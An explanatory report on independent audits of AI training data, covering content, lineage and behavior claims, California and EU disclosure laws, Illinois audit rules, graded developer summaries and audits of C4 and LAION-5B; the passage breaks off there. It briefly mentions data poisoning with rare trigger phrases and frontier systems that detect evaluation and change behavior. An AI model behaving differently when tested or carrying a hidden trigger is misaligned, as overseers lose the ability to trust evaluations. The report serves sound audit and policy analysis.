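# What independent audits of training data can and cannot verify about model behavior

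## What a training-data audit is and the three claims it can test

In a training-data audit, someone independent of the developer examines the data used to train an AI model, or the developer's claims about that data. Similar audits are older in finance and product safety, where outsiders check records that a company has reasons to present favorably. Legislators in California and the European Union have begun to require developers to describe their training data, partly in the hope that this will show how a model will behave. Whether an audit can show this depends a good deal on which data the auditor examines, because developers build current models in stages and use different data at each.

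### How developers make a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that together turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions across a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web. Few companies publish the data they use, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the data, code and intermediate versions for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one.

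The Olmo team cleaned raw web data and removed duplicates, which left a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. From this pool it drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens, deciding how much of each source to include and repeating text it rated highly. A document in the pool may therefore appear several times in the mix, or never. Developers who want to keep a subject out of a model usually filter at this point too. The team then continued training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, a step it calls midtraining, and finished with a run on long documents.

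Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Other models wrote many of the examples for Olmo 3. Its developers then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers to the same question, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a grader scores them. The grader may be a neural network trained on human judgments of which answer is better, or a simple rule that compares the attempt with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains. Much of the text that shapes the model during reinforcement learning does not exist until the training runs. An auditor who asks for the dataset gets the questions, but gets the attempts and scores only if the developer saved them.

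At deployment, the developer adds a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed prompt containing a reminder of the company's safety policy, and filters on user input. These affect what the user gets back but are not part of the training data.

People outside the field usually use "the training data" to mean only the pre-training material, and expert writing often does the same. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) uses "data audits" for searches of datasets for problem content, and discusses training on human feedback separately, under "process audits". Developers' descriptions also tend to focus on pre-training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the technical document released with the models in June 2026, has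 two paragraphs on data sources and the company's web crawler, one sentence on post-training, and a short note on hired raters. But the Olmo team made three kinds of model from one base: one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. An audit of the pre-training data alone could not have distinguished them, because all three shared it.

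### Audit, disclosure and evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Within an audit, the paper distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterizes a system. Evaluating a finished model means giving it inputs and studying the outputs. This can be part of an audit, but a developer can also do it without an outsider present or a claim to verify.

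A disclosure is the developer's own account of its data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of documentation from access to the data themselves, which can range from yes-or-no answers about a single document to a full copy. Outsiders can do little to check documentation by querying the model. Queries cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their writing, and a model can memorize a passage without reproducing it on request. A disclosure does, however, give auditors a statement specific enough to verify.

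Writers on auditing disagree about how separate an auditor must be from a company to count as independent. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish between internal auditors, who belong to the organization, external auditors hired by it, and third-party auditors it has not hired. The computer scientist Deb Raji, whose plan appears in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), favors auditors who have no contract with the company and wants regulators to arrange their access to data. Brundage and colleagues allow auditors to be paid by the company, but ask for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit.

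Strict independence is hard to achieve in data audits, because an outsider can see a closed corpus only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. A workable minimum is that the developer does not employ the auditor, choose the tests or control the conclusions, and that the auditor discloses who paid. A product team's check on its own work does not meet this minimum, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call it "evaluation" or "assurance". Such checks can still be useful. In its guidance *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, judged internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones at the time, but warned that companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would.

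### One sentence, three claims

Developers who filter dangerous material out of training data tend not to claim that their models therefore cannot help anyone with dangerous pathogens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models whose weights anyone can download, states that the company filtered out "certain harmful data" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects during pre-training, but it does not infer that the models are unable to help. Developers of biological models, which train on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose, have also filtered their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) records that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (humans, other animals, plants and fungi), and that ESM3-open's developers left out a large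 set of viral proteins.

Text filters generally use a list of telltale terms, a classifier (a smaller model that scores each document), or both in turn. The term list in *Deep Ignorance*, a filtering project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, removed about 10% of the training data.

Written out as an argument, the developer's sentence has four lines:

1. The corpus contains no material on dangerous pathogens.
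2. The developer trained this model on that corpus and on nothing else.
3. A model that never trained on such material cannot help anyone with dangerous pathogens.
4. So this model cannot help anyone with dangerous pathogens.

The opening line is a **content claim**, a claim that the corpus does or does not contain something. To test it, an auditor needs the whole corpus, a definition of the forbidden material, and a search method with a known miss rate. The last requirement is harder to meet when the corpus is large. If one token in 100,000 of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's were pathogen material that the filter had missed, the corpus would still contain 59 million tokens of it.

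The second claim is a **lineage claim**, which is that a particular model was trained on a particular corpus. Without it, the content claim describes only a collection of files, not the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that even with proof that a dataset is free of harmful material, the developer may have trained the model on a different one.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define the problem formally. A developer trains on data *D\** to produce weights *W\**, then reports to a verifier that it used some dataset *D*. The verifier wants a test that the developer will pass, with high probability, if and only if *D* is *D\**. Repeating the entire training run would come close to such a test but would take far too much computation. Choi and colleagues concede that any procedure requiring much less computation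 will almost certainly miss a false report that differs in only a few data points. Most of the difficulty is in verifying that the developer used no other data. Shen and colleagues distinguish whether the developer used the data it disclosed from whether it disclosed all the data it used, and they consider the latter very difficult to determine for an auditor who does not know what missing data to look for.

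Lines 1 and 2 together establish that the model never trained on pathogen material. To reach the **behavior claim**, that the model will or will not do something, the developer also needs line 3, which its announcement doesn't state. Inspecting data cannot confirm line 3, because it is a general statement about how models use what they trained on and what else is available to them once people use them.

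The dependence holds only for this route to the conclusion. As statements of fact the three claims can come apart in any direction:

| False claim | How it could be false while the other two are true |
|---|---|
| Content | The filter missed papers in languages that its term list does not cover. The developer did train the model on exactly this corpus, but the leftover papers were too few to make it useful to anyone. |
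| Lineage | The corpus that the auditor searched is clean. The developer also fine-tuned the model on biology answers written by an older, unfiltered model, and those answers happened to contain nothing dangerous. |
| Behavior | The corpus is clean and the developer used nothing else. The model can still piece an answer together from ordinary biology, or fetch the missing papers with a search tool. |

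Evo 2 is a real example of the behavior row. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the model retained some of the viral knowledge its makers had tried to keep out. Filtering can also reduce a behavior without eliminating it, so "cannot" is a strong word for what filters achieve. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, measured against chance.

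If someone fine-tunes a model with downloadable weights on virology papers, the result is strictly a new model with a new lineage, so the developer's claim about the original may remain true without protecting anyone. In addition to filtering training data, OpenAI simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss-120b further on web browsing and expert biology data.

Even if all three claims are true, the announcement may be wrong about what causes the behavior. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights and therefore the same training data. Fable 5 adds classifiers that detect certain biology requests, which Anthropic's own apps then send to a different model. The two products behave differently on those requests, but an audit of their training data would return the same findings for both.

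### Whether to audit the data or test the model

The case for auditing training data rests on its influence over what a model does. Even Cen and Alur, who think auditors should test the trained model, call training data one of the key determinants of a system's behavior, and *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticizes current policy for concentrating on models and overlooking the link between datasets and capabilities. Auditors can also examine the data before a model is trained on it. At that stage, an auditor only has to search the data to find a cache of pathogen protocols and have it removed. Finding the same cache after release may mean repeating pre-training, which took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, or patching a model that already has the knowledge.

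*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about an AI system, because queries reveal only the failures they trigger. The worst case is data poisoning, in which someone plants items in the training data to give the model a behavior its developer did not intend, perhaps one that only a rare phrase sets off. A tester would have to guess the phrase, but an auditor with access to the training data might find it there.

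Some frontier systems can also detect when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, which makes the results less trustworthy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Training documents don't change when an auditor inspects them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that other faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Choi and colleagues argue that knowing the data also improves the tests, because an auditor who knows that the corpus includes texts on a dangerous skill knows to ask the model about it.

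Those who would rather test the model reply that a data audit examines the wrong object. Cen and Alur mainly argue that one dataset can produce many models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm, and that these models may differ in accuracy, fairness, robustness and nearly anything else of interest. They call this "underspecification" and conclude that it is often impossible to characterize a system conclusively from its training data alone. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, give the example of hiring software, in which the same records can produce a tool that discriminates or one that does not. Querying the finished model, which they compare to crash-testing a car, yields evidence about the system that people will use. The tester can include the system prompt, filters and search tool, and can invent situations that have not yet arisen.

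Testing the model directly also has practical advantages. The same test works on models built in different ways, can be repeated after every update, and doesn't expose trade secrets or personal data. Training corpora are too big for anyone to read. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 30,000 years to finish Olmo 3's pre-training mix, so a data auditor also relies on samples and automated searches, which can miss things. Cen and Alur add that developers can easily get around strict rules about what a dataset must look like. To test the pathogen claim, virologists would ask the model hard questions with its search tool switched on. If the model helps them, the announcement is false, even if the filter worked well.

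If it does not help them, the two camps interpret the result differently. One sees direct evidence about the right system, while the other sees a finite list of questions that may have missed the one that matters. Both camps want auditors to have access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls for training data in addition to access to the system and its weights, and Cen and Alur, who treat querying the model as the minimum, accept that some audits will need more. The camps disagree about how often the failures that matter lie outside what a competent tester would think to try, and whether the data would have pointed to them.

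## What laws and proposals require and what developers have disclosed

Laws so far mostly require developers to describe their training data, without giving auditors access to the data or the model. California and the European Union require developers to publish a summary of that data. The leading developers have responded with documents so general that an outsider can test very little in them. Several American states have begun to write rules for outside auditors of AI companies, who would mainly check safety procedures.

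### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, California's Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that make generative AI systems for the public, or that materially change one by retraining or fine-tuning it, and it reaches back to systems released since January 2022. They must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they trained on. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, lists the twelve categories of information that the summary must cover:

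1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a rough range will do
4. the types of data points, including any labels
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are all in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
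8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified them, and why
10. the period of data collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

Half of these are yes-or-no questions, and a developer can answer most of the others in a sentence. Only the ninth category is relevant to a claim such as "the corpus contains no material on dangerous pathogens". In response, a developer could write that it filtered out harmful content to make its system safer. The list does not require it to define that content, say how much it removed or estimate how much the filter missed.

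The act does not provide for an auditor, name an agency to enforce it, or define "high-level summary". When Goodwin's lawyers wrote in January, the state had issued no guidance on how developers could comply without revealing trade secrets, and the lawyers could not yet tell how California would enforce the law.

xAI sued the state's attorney general to block it. The company argues that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment restricts, and that forcing it to publish a summary breaches its First Amendment right to free speech. It also told the trial court that consumers don't care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. xAI lost its bid to prevent enforcement in March 2026 and appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The appeal was still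 open in late October, when Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, wrote about it. Whitmer and Rashkovich work for a nonprofit that filed a brief against xAI, so they are not neutral, but they make a fair point about the stakes: if the First Amendment argument succeeds, companies can use it against other state AI transparency laws, including those of New York and Illinois.

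### The EU's public summary and the AI Office's powers

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Providers must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that implements the act.

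*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template in detail. The template is a six-page form in three parts. The first part covers the provider, the model and the broad kinds of data, such as text or images. The second has six subsections on data sources: public datasets, private datasets, scraped web content, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the provider respected legal limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

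The act's preamble says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, especially copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights, and should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The form is reasonable for that purpose, because a publisher can learn whether a provider scraped the web and then write to the provider or to a regulator. It is much less useful to someone worried about pathogen research in the training data. A virology paper is usually legal, so the part on illegal content does not cover it, and a provider can list "scientific articles" as a source without saying which sciences.

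Nobody could enforce the duty for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information from a provider under Article 91 of the act, evaluate a model under Article 92, and require the provider to take specific measures under Article 93. These are the strongest legal tools that any regulator in Europe or the United States has for checking a provider's summary of its training data, but they do not establish routine data audits. Article 92 covers access to the model through programming interfaces and other technical means, including source code, and does not mention the training data. Article 91 may go further, because it covers any additional information the Commission needs to assess compliance, as well as the confidential technical documentation that providers must keep, which has to describe where the data came from and how the provider curated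 them. The Commission could try to use Article 91 to obtain part of a corpus, but it would have to argue that it could not check compliance otherwise.

The Commission first used these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most powerful models, received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Separately,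 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

The Commission first used its powers over training data largely to request missing summaries. That is a sensible start, since no one can check a summary that does not exist, but it does not establish whether the published summaries are true. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. As a last resort, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the act's rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

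### American audit laws and proposals

In August 2026, Whitford (2026) reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* that US state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors to help assess the risks of advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), California and New York have similar laws on catastrophic risk but do not require an annual audit.

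The Illinois act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From 2028 each company must publish a framework setting out how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it protects unreleased weights. The auditor then examines whether the company complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

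The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not mention training data in this provision or among the items a company must publish when it releases a model. Those items include the release date, supported languages, intended uses and summaries of risk assessments.

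An auditor in Illinois could still argue for access to the training data, because the section of the act that the auditor checks also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that it had lowered the risk by removing dangerous pathogen material from its corpus, the auditor could say it needs the corpus, or at least the filter's records, to check that statement. The company could reply that its written procedures and the results of tests on the model are enough. The first audits are more than a year away, so nobody knows which reading will prevail. The act requires the auditor to state what kinds of information it reviewed, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Readers should be able to find out whether an auditor looked at any training data, unless the company redacts that part.

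The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model outputs if people could find it elsewhere in a substantially similar form, which gives companies another reason to resist scrutiny of their training data. A corpus containing thousands of public virology papers would not be a violation, and an auditor who found them would still have to show that the model added something to what a reader could already get. The legislature chose to control what models do, so the contents of the corpus matter only as evidence.

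Other states have concentrated on the auditors themselves. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for independent verification organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California bills, compares these organizations to accounting firms and expects auditors to enter a company's internal systems to verify that it follows its safety protocols and the law. Of the three states' measures, only Illinois's gives an auditor a right to see a company's materials.

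The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord on what it calls super intelligence, which the White House released on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six companies had agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

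Under the accord, outside auditors or evaluators assess whether a developer's risk controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor, and one of them might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the objection still holds. It is stronger for audits of training data, because a developer that sets the scope can leave out the training data and still call the result an independent audit.

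The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft with no legal force, has a subtitle that covers independent verification, transparency and whistleblower protection. A future federal law would probably build on what states and other countries already require. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares those rules and finds that the same measures recur, including a written safety framework, its publication and an assessment of the model's risks.

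The emphasis on procedures has practical reasons. An auditor can compare a written framework with a company's records, much as accountants already do. Testing a model is harder, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend remains "notoriously difficult." Searching trillions of tokens would require other skills. But an auditor who confirms that a company has a data-filtering policy, and that a manager signed it, learns little about what is in the corpus. China's sampling rule and court orders in copyright lawsuits have opened training data to inspection more directly than any of these American measures.

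### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to post documents under AB 2013. Lawyers at Goodwin compared the two documents in January 2026. OpenAI's briefly covers all twelve categories, while Anthropic's explains each in more detail and adds that the company collects public web pages with its own crawler. Both list broad kinds of material (public information, data from commercial partners, data from users or paid evaluators, and synthetic data) without naming any dataset. On copyright, OpenAI states that its datasets include some data that "may be protected" and some in the public domain.

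Almost any large language model fits the description in either document, so proving either one false would be hard. Neither could be used to distinguish a company's current model from its previous one, and neither contains a pathogen claim to check.

Early disclosure was even sparser in Europe. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every public summary that providers had published by January 12, 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, and found five. To grade the summaries, they built a framework from measures that experts already use, drawn from seven relevant papers out of an initial 54 on documentation and data quality. A summary's transparency score combines four measures (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness). Its usefulness score combines accessibility and comprehension, and reflects whether a reader could act on the information. Of the framework's 242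 metrics, 54 cover the general-information part of the template, 46 cover scraped data, and only 17 cover data processing, where a provider would describe how it filters illegal material.

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) graded five training data summaries, and four passed. The summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned straight A's, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. The researchers found no summary from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two on training data in other documentation. The researchers suspected that companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement, and argued that if small open-source teams could fill in the form, rich companies could too.

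The AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, and the lab has graded 64 of them.

 Blankvoort and Pandit both work at the lab, and the site applies the framework from their paper. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase. A selection of the grades gives an idea of the range:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
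| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small and open-source developers hold most of the top places. OpenAI's six graded summaries all received the same two grades, a C+ and a D+, and the grades for Anthropic's eight are nearly as uniform, which suggests that each company reuses one text with small changes. xAI has published summaries for two models in Europe and is challenging California's law in court.

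The lab also lists 46 models that need a summary, according to its preliminary analysis, but for which it found none. Google developed 14 of them. The list also includes gpt-oss, and OpenAI had announced that it filtered that model's training data. A summary might not have helped an auditor check that announcement, but it would have provided a list of source types to start from. Some of the missing summaries may exist, since providers publish them in no consistent place or format, and the lab calls finding them the hardest part of its work. Earlier in August, Euractiv also reported that many developers had given only cursory information or none.

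Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public, also found in December 2025 that the composition of training data remained among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Orr notes that the gaps were worst on how developers acquire data and on the data's characteristics. According to Shen and colleagues, the index has ten data-related indicators, which cover matters such as the data's size and composition and whether the data include copyrighted or personal material. These indicators record whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is accurate.

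Dataset documentation can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, traced the licenses of more than 1,800 text datasets, many of them popular for fine-tuning. They found that on widely used hosting sites, more than 70% of licenses were missing and error rates were above 50%. A developer who copied those labels into a summary in good faith would have published false statements. The researchers could correct the labels only because the datasets were open and they could trace each one to its origin.

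The reason developers most often give for keeping summaries short is trade secrecy. Companies spend heavily on choosing, cleaning and combining data, and they fear that a detailed list would let competitors reconstruct their methods. Lawsuits are another reason, since a precise list of books or websites would be useful to a plaintiff. Orr argues that copyright litigation has rewarded companies for being vague about what they collected. Some vagueness may be honest, because developers often cannot establish the legal status of material that reached them through third parties. Because "high-level" has no official standard, Goodwin's lawyers expected other companies to copy the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

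The trade-secret argument is much stronger against publication than against auditing. A company can show an auditor its data under a confidentiality agreement, as the Illinois act assumes for other sensitive materials. Everything that AB 2013 and the EU summary require is made public, which gives companies a reason to write as little as possible.

### Why a complete summary is still unaudited

An A+ for a fully completed EU template would show that the document is clear, complete and easy to use, but not that it is true. Blankvoort and colleagues include correctness among their measures, but a reader without the corpus can catch only errors visible from outside, such as a dead link or two figures that contradict each other. A provider that invented a tidy list of sources could therefore outscore one that gave an honest but vague account.

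Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the gap between the disclosures a law requires and the means of ensuring that they are accurate. Advocates of data disclosure often cite nutrition labels as a model. Whitmer and Rashkovich, for example, describe AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. Shen and colleagues argue that enforcement is difficult even for food, because it depends on the incentives, power and resources of everyone involved, and that AI's technical complexity makes it harder still.

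A training data summary is harder to check independently than a nutrition label. Anyone can pay a laboratory to measure the sugar in a cereal without the manufacturer's help. But most of what a data summary contains, such as whether the developer bought a dataset or when it first used it, can't be checked by testing the finished model.

Omissions are even harder to catch, since an auditor who confirms everything disclosed about twelve listed datasets may never suspect a thirteenth. Shen and colleagues think that consumers, data workers or data vendors who know a company's account is wrong may have to prompt the checking of some disclosures. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which Mätzler mentions alongside the first requests. These tools may be more useful for finding omissions than another round of questions to the providers.

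Even an enforced law can require the wrong information, a problem Shen and colleagues call the specification gap. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its datasets include personal information, but someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on their own medical history cannot find out from a "yes". Both summary laws have the same gap when it comes to model behavior. A perfectly accurate summary would support a rough content claim about kinds of sources and give the developer's own account of lineage, but it would offer little support for a behavior claim beyond a few ideas for what to test.

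The last of the three gaps Shen and colleagues describe is that even useful information may change nothing. They cite research on 18 disclosure policies in other fields, which found that public disclosures often fail because the information is poor or companies find loopholes. They also cite legal scholars who doubt that most people understand or use the disclosures they receive. Training-data summaries have a small expert readership that might make better use of them. Rights holders have lawyers, and the AI Accountability Lab reads every summary it can find, but neither can compel a company to answer a question.

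Orr objects that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents reveals little about why the developer included them, and that those reasons decide whose writing a model learns from. Web crawlers are Orr's main example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers discover pages or which pages they collect first. Research on crawlers has found that such decisions can favor older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Two companies could both report using "publicly available web pages" and have collected very different ones. Dataset documentation also tends to present an improvised process as a clean sequence of steps, which makes contestable decisions look inevitable.

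Decisions about which data to keep matter for behavior as well as fairness. Neither AB 2013's categories nor the main headings of the EU template would reveal decisions like those the Olmo team made in turning its pool into its mix, because the pool and the mix could have identical source lists. Orr would like developers to disclose their practices and reasons, and an auditor would learn more from those than from another list of categories. But a stated reason is even harder to check than a stated source. If a developer says it dropped a set of biology papers for safety, an outsider would need the company's internal records from that time to know whether the real reason was safety, cost or a threatened lawsuit.

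## Inspections of openly available web datasets

Some research groups publish their training corpus, so outsiders can search it without relying on anyone's description. Many of these corpora are filtered from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. They hold hundreds of millions or billions of items, so auditors run software over all or a sample of the corpus and manually check a small part of what the software flags.

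### How auditors search billions of items

The most basic method is exact text search. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built search and counting tools for ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Their search tool uses an index that records which documents contain each word. They used it to search four of the corpora for questions from 82 standard tests of language models. Every question from one test, COPA, appeared in the RedPajama corpus, but most of the tests did not appear in any of the four. Such searches help people who test models, because a model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the skill being tested.

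Exact search misses a question if even one word has been changed. A looser search looks for shared runs of words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 team used runs of 8 to 13 words. A looser search catches partial copies, but it also flags stock phrases and still misses paraphrases and translations.

To find personal data, auditors write a rule that describes what an email address or phone number looks like. Elazar's team checked 100 random matches by hand for each kind of data in each corpus. In RedPajama, 94 of the 100 phone number matches were real, while in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, only 7 were. So the same rule can be reliable on one corpus and nearly useless on another. The check measures only false alarms. To learn how many phone numbers the rule missed, auditors would have to read text it had not flagged.

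Duplicate counts rely on hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's contents. Two documents with the same hash are almost certainly identical, and by this measure about half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates. A model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data. But changing a single character changes the hash, so this method misses near-copies. C4, a corpus whose makers had removed exact duplicates, still contained clusters of almost identical pages from a phone-lookup site, each with a different number. Elazar and colleagues found such clusters by noticing that unusually many documents had exactly the same length.

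Auditors can also use hashes to find known illegal images, because child-protection organizations keep lists of those images' hashes, but this method cannot find an image that nobody has reported. An ordinary cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is designed to match an image even after someone has resized or slightly altered it.

Classifiers can find new material, but their results depend heavily on how their developers defined the target. Elazar's team measured toxic language with a trained classifier and with a list of toxic terms. Depending on the corpus, the classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, and the list flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%.

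Human reviewers catch many of the false positives, but they also disagree with each other. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues asked two people to label the perceived race of people in 648 images. The two labelers' agreement with each other was 0.65, and their average agreement with the classifier was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perceived race is so subjective that there may be no correct answer to measure the classifier against.

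### C4 and the side effects of a word filter

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google used it to train T5, an early large language model. C4 has 156 billion tokens, less than 3% as many as Olmo 3's pre-training mix, so the 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. The audit was one of the first to document a web-scale corpus in detail, and it examined what the filters removed, which few audits do.

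The largest single source of text was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of those documents were probably machine translations. Some had first been scanned from paper, which introduced the usual scanning errors.

C4's creators had discarded every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally made to keep obscenities out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge's team rebuilt the corpus without this filter and compared the two versions. They grouped a random sample of 100,000 discarded documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. When the team read 50 discarded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual.

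The filter also discarded 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The documents were labeled by a model built from 60 million tweets and US census data, which may well mislabel ordinary web pages. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the labeling errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a nearly sevenfold gap.

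Dodge's team recommended against using word lists to filter web data, but developers still use them, as in EleutherAI's filtering project. A list of pathogen terms would probably have similar side effects, removing vaccine leaflets and farming advice while missing a laboratory protocol that used none of the listed words. Later audits had some influence on how people build corpora. Dolma's developers drew on Elazar's work while assembling their newer open corpus, and found bugs in their own deduplication software.

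### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2022, the non-profit research group LAION released LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the web. Each link comes with a caption and some automatically generated scores, including one for how likely the image is to be unsafe for work. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites. Developers used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

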